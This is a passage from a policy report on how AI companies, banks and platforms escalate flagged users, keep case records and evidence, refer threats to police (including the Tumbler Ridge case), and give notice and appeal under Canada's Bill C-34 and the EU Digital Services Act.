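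Canadian officials have had mixed success in getting more information from OpenAI. In April 2026 the country's AI safety institute gained access to all of the company's "protocols", according to the minister quoted in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information on its policies and practices, and in September ordered it to hand over documents. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

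### What Anthropic and Meta publish

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes more numbers but less about how cases are escalated. *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Reviewing them all at twelve minutes each would have taken about 3,200 people the full six months, so software probably made most of the bans without human review. Anthropic also reports that 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded, which is the closest either company comes to publishing an error rate for its bans. Anthropic does not say there who handles a suspected threat to life, or how many violent users it refers to the police.

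Outsiders know more about part of Meta's escalation path because the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, examined it in 2022. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta gave posts by certain prominent users extra human review before deciding whether to remove them. A post could go from a regional team to a specialist escalation team and sometimes to senior managers. Decisions took more than five days on average, and the post could stay up in the meantime. The Board concluded that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Extra levels of review can therefore protect an operator's favoured customers to the detriment of others.

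### How a bank gets from an alert to a filing decision

Banks settled many of these questions long ago because the law can require them to report suspicious activity. The case of the student with eleven incoming transfers can illustrate the three steps of a typical escalation path.

1. An analyst looks at the alert. If the customer's file explains the transfers, she closes the alert and writes down why. If it doesn't, she opens a case.
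2. An investigator examines several months of payments, the people who sent the money and the account that received it. He may ask the student an ordinary question about the transfers. If she sends him a booking for a ski chalet and the senders are all club members, he closes the case. If two of the senders have told their own banks that someone tricked them, he writes an account of the facts and recommends a report.
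3. A designated officer decides whether to file the report with the authorities.

In Britain, the officer in the last step is the nominated officer, usually the bank's money laundering reporting officer. An employee who passes a suspicion to this officer has generally met their legal duty. The officer must then decide whether to report the suspicion, and can go to prison for failing to do so when the law requires it.

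Under American examiners' guidance, one person or a committee may decide whether a bank files a report, but the bank should have a clear process for making that decision. If the bank followed its process and decided not to file, examiners should not criticise the decision unless the failure to file was significant or the bank acted in bad faith. This gives the bank a good reason to keep records, even though American regulators confirmed in October 2025 that no rule requires it to document a decision not to file.

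An AI company could also name an officer, require written reasons and protect honest judgement. It should be more careful about copying the threat of prison, because an officer who fears punishment only for failing to report will report whenever she is in doubt. A needless call to the police usually does more harm than a needless bank report.

### Where escalation breaks down

**Nobody owns the decision.** According to Mint, OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 to discuss about ten cases and decide when to call the police. A group drawn from several teams is well suited to writing criteria but poorly suited to handling a live case, because everyone can assume that someone else will act.

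Jane Doe's lawsuit describes what can happen when different teams handle parts of one case. According to her court filing, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), OpenAI upheld the ban on her former partner after a careful review, then lifted it the next day and apologised to him. When she later reported him, the company allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing.

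Each case should have one named owner until it closes. Appeals and complaints about the user should go into that case. Nobody should lift a ban for violence without the owner's agreement or a decision from the next level up. If the owner misses a deadline, the case should move up automatically.

**The case falls just below a threshold.** In June 2025, some OpenAI staff wanted to tell the police about the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, but the company found that the account did not show the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria.

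An operator should keep a list of such near misses. A second investigator who hasn't seen the first one's verdict should review each of them within a few days, and the operator should go through the list again whenever it changes its criteria. According to Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to do something similar by applying its new standards to previously flagged cases, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, confirmed that it was doing so.

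Reviewing a near miss again has limited value if the operator has already banned the user, because the old account produces no new conversations to read and the user may return under a new one. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who opened new accounts, but the company discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after her name became public.

After a ban for violence, an operator can keep a few identifiers, such as a phone number, payment card or device, and compare them with those of new accounts. A match should reopen the old case at its old severity level and send it straight to an investigator, so that the new account doesn't start with a clean record. A match shouldn't trigger an automatic ban, since the new user may be the banned person's brother, who shares the computer, or a stranger who bought the phone second-hand.

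OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to speak up about serious safety risks, lets them do so anonymously and forbids retaliation. This should help an employee who thinks the company generally handles violent users badly, but it is probably too slow for an investigator who disagrees with a decision about a user and thinks that user will attack someone that night.

An investigator needs a way to object within the case itself. If she objects in writing, the case should go to the next level at once, and whoever decides it there should have to answer her in writing before the time limit runs out. If investigators use this right a dozen times a month, the criteria probably need changing.

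**Commercial interests may influence escalation decisions.** Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled investigators who wanted to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Kwon told Bond that the head of that team was not involved in the decision and that public relations played no part in it. The courts have not yet tested either account.

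An operator can reduce the risk by keeping sales, lobbying and public relations staff out of individual cases, and by recording the name of everyone who gives an opinion. The record would also help the operator disprove a false accusation. The Oversight Board similarly recommended that Meta's public policy teams have no influence over who got extra protection under cross-check.

Independence also depends on whom the decision-maker reports to. OpenAI's investigators report to an executive in charge of strategy, who may well care about safety but also has to consider the company's business. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants an independent authority over AI companies because the only people who now check the safety systems also make money from them. An operator could partly meet his objection by having an outside expert read a random sample of refused referrals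 each quarter.

### What goes in the case record

Every remedy above depends on a good case record. These fields would suit any of the five kinds of operator:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Account | Case number, account identifiers, linked accounts and earlier cases |
| Origin | The detector or complaint behind the flag, the time, the score, the threshold and the software version |
| Evidence | The messages, payments or trips in question, with enough context to judge them, and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes |
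| Severity | The level, and the time and reason for each change |
| Access | Who opened the case, what they looked at and for how long |
| Advice | Each expert, manager or AI model consulted, and the advice they gave |
| Decision | Who decided what, when and under which rule |
| Reasons | The main facts for and against, and why a milder action would not have been enough |
| Dissent | Who disagreed and why, with the reply |
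| Action | Each warning, restriction, ban or referral, and what the operator told the user |
| Appeal | Any new evidence, who considered it and the result |
| System fault | Any error in the software or the review that the case exposed, and whom the reviewer told |
| Deletion | The date for deleting the file, and any legal reason to keep it longer |

The case record lets a new reviewer judge an appeal without relying on the first reviewer's memory. The user may have no evidence to offer. When ChatGPT detects a request for child abuse images, it hides the flagged chat from the user's history, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. There are good reasons to hide such a chat, but a novelist or researcher who thinks the software misread her words can't quote them in the appeal.

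An auditor can compare a reviewer's written reasons with the access log. If the reviewer wrote that a threat had built up over three months but spent 40 seconds on a single message, the log doesn't support the stated reasons. Uber could have used such evidence in the Amsterdam case.

When the flagging system goes wrong, the record helps the operator find everyone affected. The reviewer who cleared the ride-hailing driver would enter the bridge closure under "reasons" and the outdated map under "system fault". Engineers could then look for every other driver who took the same detour and was flagged with that version of the map. The record also shows when the operator first learned of the error, and deadlines for reporting to a regulator often start then.

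### Who may read private conversations

Reviewers need context, but each extra message they read reduces the user's privacy. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and have confidentiality duties. According to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, Anthropic says that for its most capable models, only a small group of approved reviewers can see flagged data, their tools prevent them from exporting or downloading it, and it logs every access in a record nobody can alter.

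A sensible arrangement gives staff access to a user's conversations in stages. The first reviewer sees the flagged passage and the messages around it. If she needs the whole conversation, she enters a reason and the software opens it. Only an investigator can read the user's other conversations or search for linked accounts. These restrictions slow the reviewer by a few seconds and leave a record if she looks up someone she knows, such as a former partner.

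Someone has to check the access trail. The operator could have a privacy officer look at a random sample of accesses each month, plus every case in which a reviewer opened an account that had no flag.

### How long to keep the evidence

The legal minimum for keeping records depends on the operator and the type of data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs will apply to providers as well as deployers, but only for high-risk systems, which usually won't include an AI company's system for finding violent users. EU and British banks generally keep customer records for five years after the relationship ends. American banks keep each suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years after filing. American online services have to preserve the contents of their reports on child sexual exploitation for one year.

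Six months can be too short. In the Tumbler Ridge case, eight months passed between the flag and the attack.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days to support its safety work, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Business customers who could previously ask Anthropic to keep nothing can't do so with these models. The policy gives Anthropic a month to spot patterns across conversations, but it also requires storing the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

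Different parts of a record can also expire at different times. An older version of Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* allowed the company to keep flagged prompts on its consumer services for up to two years and safety classifier scores for up to seven. Between the second year and the seventh, the company could have known that a user had once scored highly for some kind of abuse but been unable to check the score. An operator that deletes the evidence should normally delete the score too, or at least cut its link to the user.

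Under the GDPR, an operator may keep personal data only for as long as it needs it. The possibility that old conversations might be useful one day is not enough reason to keep them. People can ask the operator to erase their data, but it can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

Most of the difficulty concerns people whom reviewers have cleared. The AI company clears about 9,800 accounts a month, so if it kept every file, it would have nearly 118,000 after a year. A few would be on dangerous users whom reviewers had wrongly cleared. The rest would be on people whom the software had wrongly flagged for violence, and a leak could ruin some of their lives. If the company deleted the files after 90 days, it would hold about 29,000 at a time, but it couldn't go back to older ones when it changed its criteria.

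The company could keep case files for different lengths of time depending on the outcome. It could delete most cleared cases after 90 days and keep a random 5%, without names, for a year to check its reviewers' work. It might keep near misses for two years, since it is most likely to need those again. For bans, it could keep the relevant passages until the time for appeals and lawsuits had passed, and delete the rest of the conversation sooner. If a court case or police investigation began, the company would stop deleting any related material.

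## When a flagged user is reported to the police or another authority

Operators resolve most flagged cases internally, with a dismissal, a warning or a ban. In a few, they also report the user to an outside authority. An operator can lift a mistaken ban within minutes, but it can't undo a visit from armed police after a mistaken report, or an attack that a report might have prevented. The law requires a report for some kinds of conduct. For most threats of violence in the United States and Canada, it only permits one, and each operator sets its own threshold.

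### Reports that the law requires

**Child sexual abuse material.** Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, an American online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its systems must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible. Because the material only has to be "apparent", the service doesn't have to prove a child's age or the user's intent. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means persuading a child into sexual activity. A large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

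The statute does not require a service to search for such material. If Congress ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. A law that made AI companies search private conversations for planned violence could have the same problem.

**Suspicious payments.** An American bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, when it suspects that transactions of $5,000 or more involve money laundering or certain other crimes. It must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts behind the report, or within 60 if it can't identify a suspect. If the matter needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone the police. British banks must report to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. A British bank that wants the agency's consent before it lets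 a payment through may have to wait up to seven working days for an answer, and at least another 31 days if the agency refuses.

Tipping off the customer is an offence in both countries. Suppose the bank reports the student who received eleven transfers. When she rings to ask why her payments have stopped, the staff can't mention the report, even if she has a ski chalet booking that would explain the transfers. Secrecy stops launderers from moving their money, but it makes it harder for an innocent customer to clear her name.

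**Threats to life in the EU.** Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. If a hosting service learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen.

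Social platforms are clearly hosting services. Chatbots are a less certain case, although one that saves conversations does store what its users typed. If Article 18 applies to chatbots, the EU's threshold for reporting is lower than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" test, because a crime can be likely without being imminent. Notes in which staff argued that a user was a real threat would then be strong evidence that the company had a suspicion and should have reported it.

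### Reports that the law only permits

No general federal law in the United States requires an online service to report a user who threatens violence. The Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. 2702) restricts such reports because it generally forbids email and similar services to disclose what their users write. One exception allows a service to disclose this to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay".

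This exception may help explain why AI companies look for imminent danger. A credible plan for an attack months away might not count as an emergency. A company could instead argue that the user agreed to disclosure by accepting its privacy policy, but that argument is legally weaker than a clear exception.

The Act may not cover chatbots. In December 2026, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether to keep court documents secret, so other courts may disagree. If the Act does not cover chatbots, AI companies can report users early more freely, but users have less protection from disclosure.

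In Europe, the GDPR generally treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest if the operator reports individual cases and sends only relevant data. This would not justify sending the police a daily list of everyone who scored above a threshold.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Reviewers examined the account, and staff disagreed about whether to tell the police, though it is not clear how many wanted to. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The mother of a wounded girl put the number at 12 in a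 statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). No court has tested either figure.

OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules on violence but did not call the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent" planning. The user got around the ban with a second account. OpenAI's lawyers say that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. By these figures, she still used ChatGPT for months after the ban.

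On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

OpenAI then disclosed the ban and wrote to Canada's AI minister that it would now refer the same account under its more flexible criteria. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, so it seems to have relaxed the evidence it needs more than the test itself.

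Families of the victims began suing in California that month. Their lawyers said that Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and often gives nothing to the relatives of a child who was killed. In September, witnesses to the attack announced 30 more lawsuits. The premier blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

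British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September 2026. It accuses OpenAI and Altman of negligence, of aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and of supplying a defective product. The province wants money for a new school, among other things, and claims one phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) "could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

These are allegations, and the claim about the telephone call will be hard to prove. A call in June 2025 would have given the police eight months to act. Their options would have depended on the conversations, on anything they already knew about her, and on whether Canadian law allowed them to search the house or remove weapons. A referral could have made the attack less likely, but might not have prevented it.

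OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that the company had no duty to call the police. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. One plaintiff wants the court to apply a similar duty here. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

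On 3 December the judge refused to keep most of the user's conversations secret, but she allowed the court to black out weapon-making instructions and a personal name. OpenAI had argued that publication could harm the Canadian police investigation, but the RCMP had not asked her to seal the material, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The judge set 8 December for filing the lawsuits largely unredacted, which should help outsiders assess OpenAI's decision. She was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia on 17 December. As of early December, no court had decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

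British Columbia's privacy commissioner is separately investigating how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its answers could have influenced the user's behaviour, according to The Canadian Press.

### Referrals in Florida, Texas and California

AI companies did refer some users to the police in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* describes four cases that reached the police:

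| Place | What the user allegedly wrote | Who told the authorities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee County, Florida | In September, that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office; the next day she mentioned a new gun | Anthropic | Arrest and a felony charge |
| Florida | In March, that he would kill his former girlfriend | OpenAI | Guilty plea in August; eight years' probation |
| San Antonio, Texas | In August, questions about shooting at a nearby primary school | The FBI alerted local police; the article does not identify its source | Arrest and a felony charge |
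| San Francisco, California | In August, a threat against Anthropic's chief executive and a claim to have bought a rifle | Anthropic | No arrest or charge |

The woman in Lee County told police that the conversation was a sort of diary. Florida's law covers threats sent in any way that lets another person view them. A court may therefore have to decide whether someone who writes to a chatbot is sending a threat to anybody, especially if a reviewer is the only person who reads it.

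The arrests do not show that anyone would have carried out an attack. Police may also have prevented an attack in San Francisco without arresting anyone, for example by speaking to the user. Arrests are more likely to make the news than visits that find nothing, so these four cases probably make referrals seem right more often than they are.

The San Francisco case also involved a conflict of interest, because the company had to assess a threat against its own head. An operator should judge threats against its executives by the same criteria as any other threat, and could ask an outside expert to check those cases.

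OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which appears to be the only recent official count published by a major AI company. The company has not published how many of the referred users the police judged dangerous.

Anthropic's report on government requests lists no emergency requests from law enforcement in the second half of 2025. The report does not count referrals that the company makes on its own initiative, so Anthropic may still have made some.

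Facebook said in 2018 that its suicide-prevention tools had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. The US Attorney General must tell Congress each year how many accounts were the subject of emergency disclosures to the Department of Justice, and summarise why providers made disclosures in investigations that closed without charges. That count leaves out referrals to local police and does not compare companies.

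### What child abuse reports show about volume and quality

There is far more evidence on reports to NCMEC, which received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the drop came from a change that let platforms bundle reports about the same widely shared item. At this volume, even a small share of defective reports can waste a lot of time. In 2023, more than 4% of reports from technology companies, which would be about 1.4 million, had too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence happened or which police force should investigate.

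*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, drew on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police forces and other organisations. Police officers said they struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports can look similar even when one concerns a man who shared an old picture and the other a man who is abusing a child now. Some platforms also reported memes without noting that users had shared them as a joke or in outrage, so officers spent time finding this out themselves.

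Police in other countries receive many NCMEC reports that they can't use. Germany's federal police received about 205,000 in 2024 and judged that almost half described nothing criminal under German law. Irish police confirmed abuse material in only about a fifth of the 4,192 referrals they received in 2020, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. A report can concern a real crime but lack the details needed to investigate it, so the remaining referrals were not all mistakes by the software.

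The number of reports can also rise without helping any children. NCMEC received more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it collected to train AI models. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports because the company had not said where the material came from.

Human review can make a report more accurate and more useful in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court covering California and other western states held that police needed a warrant to look at files that Google's software had matched to known abuse images and reported without any employee opening them. If an employee had viewed the files first, the police could probably have looked at them without a warrant. The Stanford study recommends that platforms tell NCMEC clearly whether a person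 has viewed each file.

Predicting violence is harder than recognising a known picture, so unreviewed reports of threats would probably be even less useful. But there are far fewer of them, so an AI company that makes a few hundred referrals a quarter can have an investigator spend several hours on each, which no platform could do for millions of pictures.

### What a lower threshold would catch

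After human review, about 30% of the AI company's 285 escalated accounts are dangerous. Suppose its investigators sort those accounts into three groups:

| Group | Accounts | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit plan | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Serious signs but no stated plan | 95 | 35 | 60 | 37% |
| Weak signs | 150 | 14 | 136 | 9% |

If the company refers only the first group, nine in ten referrals are correct, but the police don't learn about 49 of the 85 dangerous users. Adding the second group refers another 35 dangerous users and 60 more harmless people. The combined precision of 53% makes the lower threshold look better than it is, because only 37% of the added referrals are correct. Adding the third group would mean referring about ten harmless people for each additional dangerous one.

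The case for including the second group is strong. People who plan attacks often reveal their intentions without giving a date. The US Secret Service studied 67 foiled plots against schools in *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021) and found that nearly all the plotters had told someone what they intended. Police can also check facts that an AI company can't see, such as whether the user owns a gun or a former partner has asked for protection, so a company that waits for proof of a plan may be waiting for evidence that only the police could find.

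However, these plots are not a fair sample, because the study covers only discovered plots, and plotters who tell someone are more likely to be discovered. The study also can't show how many people say violent things and never act on them, though many do. It supports taking threats seriously, but it doesn't show how many to report to the police.

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and a referral puts those words in a police file, perhaps for years. If companies refer users more readily, police can learn what people wrote in private without the warrant they would normally need. A company can limit the harm by having a person decide on each referral and by sending only the relevant passages. This protects privacy much better than sending whole conversations, but it does little for a harmless user whose messages, written in distress, are now in police records.

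Someone with frightening thoughts may keep them to himself instead of seeking help if he expects a chatbot to call the police. Therapists face a similar problem. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compares American states over time and estimates that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5%. Edwards suggests that patients say less or that therapists avoid treating dangerous ones. This is one observational study of therapists, not chatbots, but it suggests that a duty to report could lead to some deaths as well as prevent others.

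Fewer users would probably keep quiet for fear of being reported if companies explained clearly what they report to the authorities. A user who knows that describing violent thoughts won't get them reported, but that naming a victim and buying a weapon could, has less reason to hide those thoughts. Companies must also follow their stated policy, because a single news story about police visiting a novelist could make users stop trusting it.

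A police visit can harm the user. According to a Washington Post database, about one in five people whom American police shot dead between 2015 and 2024 had signs of mental illness. A visit can also be dangerous for the officers if the user has a gun. A referral doesn't have to lead to armed police at the door. Officers can check their records first, telephone, or bring a mental health worker, and they are more likely to choose well if the operator tells them what it doesn't know.

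Police are often the wrong people to help someone who is a danger only to themselves. OpenAI said in August 2025 that, to respect users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI can notify the parent when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. In April 2026 it announced a similar feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact to be notified.

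Officers who receive too many weak referrals may miss a good one. Banks have a strong incentive to report whenever they are in doubt, and American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. When the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, surveyed 19 large banks about their reporting in 2017, the median bank had heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. That figure understates how useful the reports are, since police can search them without contacting the bank, but many probably made no difference to any investigation.

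Violence referrals are far below that number. A few hundred a quarter, spread across many police forces, won't overwhelm any of them. Self-harm referrals could be far more numerous. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week.

On balance, dropping the requirement that an attack be imminent is easier to justify than dropping the requirement that the threat be credible. If imminence only means that an attack may happen soon, it helps reviewers decide how quickly to report a threat but is little help in judging whether the danger is real. A user who names a victim and describes getting a gun is worth referring even if he gives no date, provided that the law allows it. Angry talk without any sign of preparation usually isn't, however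 soon the user says he will act. In the example, reviewers would refer the explicit plans, along with any cases in the second group where the user seems to have taken a real step, such as buying a weapon or watching the victim's house.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. The bill would require chatbot services to be open about their reporting thresholds in crisis situations, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). It would not require an AI company to report a dangerous user to the police.

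Under Bill C-34, each regulated chatbot service would submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. According to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, the plan would have to describe the service's criteria and processes, "if any," for telling the RCMP about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. The words "if any" leave a large gap, because a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

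The bill goes into more detail for social media. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* quotes a clause that requires platforms to state how many times they notified the police, which forces they notified and in what circumstances. Another clause bars platforms from mentioning any report to the police when they tell a user about action on a flagged post. If the published plans include these counts, Canadians will be able to compare how often platforms notify the police, which nobody can do at present.

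If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm himself or seriously injure someone else, the bill would also require the chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct him to a crisis service with a person available at that moment, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). This could help a user who wants to talk to someone, but it would do less about a user who ignores the suggestion and carries on planning.

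The regulator could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines could go higher. Most of the detail depends on future regulations, and it is uncertain which chatbots the bill covers. ChatGPT and Claude clearly meet four of the five parts of the definition, according to Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* The fifth part is whether people could use the system to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship. Both probably meet that too, because the definition depends only on what a system is capable of.

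Critics think the bill would lead to too many referrals. The Epoch Times article argues that companies will treat the disclosure rule as encouragement to give police private conversations that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. That could happen, particularly if the regulator criticises companies only for missed cases. But published criteria would also expose a company that refers people for very little, as long as the regulator checks for unnecessary referrals as well as missed cases.

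Bill C-34 is not yet law. It passed second reading in the House of Commons on 29 October 2026, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre*, and went to the heritage committee. In early December the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The bill must still get through its remaining stages in the House and pass the Senate (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). DLA Piper expects that it could be years before all the provisions apply, even if Parliament moves quickly.

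### What a usable referral contains

A police officer who receives a referral at two in the morning needs to know who may be in danger, where, and how sure the operator is. A good referral for suspected violence would include:

- **The danger:** the possible victim, place, weapon and time, with each marked as stated, inferred or unknown.
- **The user:** name, telephone number, email address and likely location, with the source of each. A billing address is much better evidence of where someone lives than an internet address, which may belong to a VPN.
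- **The words:** the exact passages and enough of the conversation around them to judge the tone, with dates, times and the time zone.
- **Reasons for doubt:** any sign that the user was writing fiction or joking, or that someone else was using the account.
- **The review:** how the operator found the conversation, whether a person read it, and what that person concluded. A software score on its own is of little use to an officer.
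- **Safety:** signs that the user may be armed, suicidal or living with children.
- **What the operator has done:** whether it has banned the user, what it has told them, and which other authorities it has contacted.
- **Follow-up:** a case number, a telephone number that someone answers at any hour, and confirmation that the operator is preserving the evidence.

The operator should leave out the rest of the user's history. If the police want more, they can seek a court order or, in an emergency, ask the operator again.

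Banning a user before the police arrive may warn him or make him angrier, but leaving the account open may let him get more help with his plan from the chatbot. The operator could restrict its answers and ask the police before closing the account, unless waiting would put someone at greater risk.

### Who should receive it across borders

The right authority depends on the kind of case and on where the people are:

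| Case | Where to send it |
|---|---|
| An attack that may be hours away | The emergency service where the intended victim is, with a copy to the national police |
| A credible threat with no date | The police where the user lives, or a national body such as the FBI or RCMP if the operator doesn't know the local force |
| A threat to life covered by Article 18 in the EU | The authorities of the country where the crime, suspect or victim is. If the operator can't tell which, the authorities where it has its base or legal representative, or Europol |
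| Child sexual abuse material on an American service | NCMEC, which passes reports to police abroad |
| Suspicious payments | The financial intelligence unit in the bank's own country |

The emergency exception in section 2702 allows American companies to disclose to a "governmental entity", which the law defines as an American one. If the Act covers chatbots, a company that wants to send a Canadian user's conversation to the RCMP may be on firmer legal ground if it goes through the FBI. This takes longer, because the FBI has to contact the RCMP before the RCMP can contact officers near the user. The company should agree on the route with both agencies beforehand. It should also telephone whoever receives an urgent referral, because an email sent on Friday night may not be opened until Monday.

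An operator shouldn't automatically send a referral to a user's local police. A conversation about violence might also reveal that the user is gay or belongs to a banned political party, and in some countries the police could be a greater danger to him than he is to anyone else. A senior lawyer should decide each of these cases individually. The operator might warn the intended victim directly, or leave out of the referral anything the police could use to persecute the user.

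The operator should ask the police what they found and add the answer to the case record. Many forces won't reply, and some can't for legal reasons. Replies from even some of them would help the operator see whether the cases it considers credible are real. Without replies, it could make hundreds of referrals a quarter and never learn how many sent officers to the home of someone harmless.

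## Notice, appeal and restoration for the flagged user

Most flagged users never hear from the police. They are more likely to lose their account, along with any messages, customers or money tied to it. A user whose account is suspended by mistake has to find out why, persuade someone to review the decision, and recover what they lost.

Suppose a fencing coach in Lyon sells lessons through her club's page on a large social platform. She posts, "On Saturday we slaughter Dijon," referring to the visiting team. The platform's software wrongly flags the post as a threat and suspends her account. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the platform must give her reasons (Article 17) and consider her complaint (Article 20), and she can take the dispute to an independent body (Article 21).

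### Which operators the Act covers

Article 17 applies to all hosting services. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. Most small companies are exempt from these two articles. All three articles apply to large social platforms.

These articles don't cover banks and benefits agencies when they flag payments or claims. They generally don't cover ride-hailing companies either, because the EU's Court of Justice treats a service like Uber's as transport. Ride-hailing drivers will have to rely on the Platform Work Directive for written reasons and a review.

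AI chatbots are harder to classify. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot it had designated this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to September (OpenAI, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*).

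ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) brings extra duties from January 2027, such as yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) does not list notice or appeal among these duties. A search engine isn't automatically a hosting service or an online platform, so the designation alone probably gives a banned ChatGPT user no rights under Articles 17, 20 and 21.

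Individual features may still give users those rights. People can publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, in a public catalogue that looks much like an online platform. Storing a private conversation without publishing it looks like hosting at most. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers both, and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't specify which. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of its Claude.ai service. Neither report makes clear whether a user banned over a private conversation has a right to appeal under the Act.

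OpenAI promises less in its general policy than the Act requires of a platform. It says it "may notify" a user of its reasons and "may reassess" the decision after an appeal, and it sets no time limit.

### What the notice must contain

The platform must send the coach a clear and specific statement of reasons no later than the day the suspension starts. It doesn't have to warn her beforehand. Article 17 requires the statement to cover:

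- the type of restriction, where it applies and how long it lasts;
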